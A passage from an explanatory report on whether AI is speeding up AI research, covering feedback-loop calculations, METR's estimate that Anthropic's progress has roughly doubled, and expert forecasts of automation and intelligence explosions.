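Each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured the actual gain, so Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. The average gain per point is then:

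ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

This is about 9 per cent, or slightly over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach that threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The table shows how the answer changes when only one input changes. The strength of the loop must exceed 1.

| Change | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
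|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| A tenfold gain in efficiency adds 20 points instead of 15 | 12% | 9% | 0.75 |
| AI had already raised research effort 1.3-fold in early 2025 | 15% | 7% | 0.46 |
| Labour has a weight of only 0.55 in research effort | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |
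| AI has doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

The conclusion reverses only if efficiency grows faster, which is hard to reconcile with how the index has risen. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range Cunningham and colleagues cite. If efficiency also triples every year, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. Anthropic's own version was rising by about 15.5 points a year until late 2025, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year. To fit the slower rise, a tenfold gain in efficiency would have to add only about 9 points, and the gain needed per point would go back up to about 12 per cent.

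Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on staff surveys. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Research from 2023 implies that one index point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. At the higher figure, the company would reach the threshold once it spent about half its research budget on running AI researchers, but at the lower figure, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. Cunningham and colleagues thought it was probably still low, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising fast.

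The gain from each point could also have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. By his square-root rule, the rise between those two periods made researchers about 1.5 times as productive. Anthropic's index rose by about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the gain was about 5 per cent per point. This estimate is very rough and counts only help with coding, but it gives no sign that the newer models had reached the threshold by the spring.

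### Anthropic's faster progress

The strongest evidence since then comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

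Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its high scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

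Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. The company's public statements were also more cautious than its internal figures. In August it said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

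If METR is right, software is improving far faster than the September calibration assumed. On that calibration's figures, the old pace of 15.5 points a year means algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every nine months. To reach 1.9 times that pace if training compute grew no faster, efficiency would have to double in less than three months. The feedback is therefore probably stronger than the calibration suggested.

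The feedback from AI to AI research may still be too weak to sustain itself, since Anthropic was also adding staff and chips while its progress sped up. Progress can also speed up suddenly for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length, and before AI agents could do much research.

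In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is AI doubling the earlier pace. This follows from METR's central estimate. She also calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends on the acceleration sustaining itself, which METR's data do not establish.

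### Forecasts of automation

Many forecasts that people quote in this debate are about when AI will be able to do AI research, not whether progress would then accelerate. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that "could autonomously build its own successor." His forecast could come true without any acceleration if each successor took longer to build than the last.

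OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and tentatively expect AI to be able to do research projects that take people months by mid-2028. These forecasters work for or with companies trying to build such systems, so they know more than outsiders but may also be too optimistic about their own plans.

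In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 estimates of r, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also from November, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. They disagree mostly about when AI will acquire the remaining skills, including those that are hard to test, so a precise value of β would not settle the disagreement.

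### Forecasts of acceleration

In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The estimate combines the chance that AI takes over the research with the chance that progress then speeds up.

METR (2025) tried to separate them in a pilot study in August 2025, with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Among other things, METR asked participants how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report the answers to a broader question, about how likely growth in effective compute was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

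With so few people, the gap between the groups may not mean much. The forecasts also predate the progress of 2026. If index points measure effective compute as the calibration assumes, METR's estimate implies that growth at one company, Anthropic, is already 1.9 times as fast as before. A tripling by 2029 now looks considerably more likely than either group thought.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) takes full automation as given and considers three feedback loops, each of which could sustain acceleration by itself:

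| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance of sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| AI designs better chips | About 4 | About 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | More than 1 | About 80% |

Forethought puts the chance at about 75 per cent if the first two loops work together, and about 90 per cent if all three do. These figures leave out regulation and other human limits.

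The estimate for software depends most on rising difficulty, because r is so close to 1. For chip design, r is well above 1. Forethought started with an r of 5, lowered it to 3 because researchers supply only part of the input, doubled it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and then reduced it to 4 because easy improvements will run out. Chip production depends least on rising difficulty, since twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories without inventing anything. This loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it would be among the slowest to start because factories take years to build.

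The distinction between automation and acceleration matters when forecasts are combined. Clark gives a 60 per cent chance of automation by the end of 2028, and Forethought gives a 50 per cent chance that software alone would then produce accelerating progress. Someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of accelerating progress from software alone at only 30 per cent. Better evidence that problems get harder quickly would lower Forethought's estimate without changing Clark's.

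AI researchers also disagree more about acceleration than about automation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

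They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many of them had published on self-improvement or related topics, so their answers are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The company researchers could see more closely how much AI was already helping, but they also had more to gain from believing that it would soon help much more.
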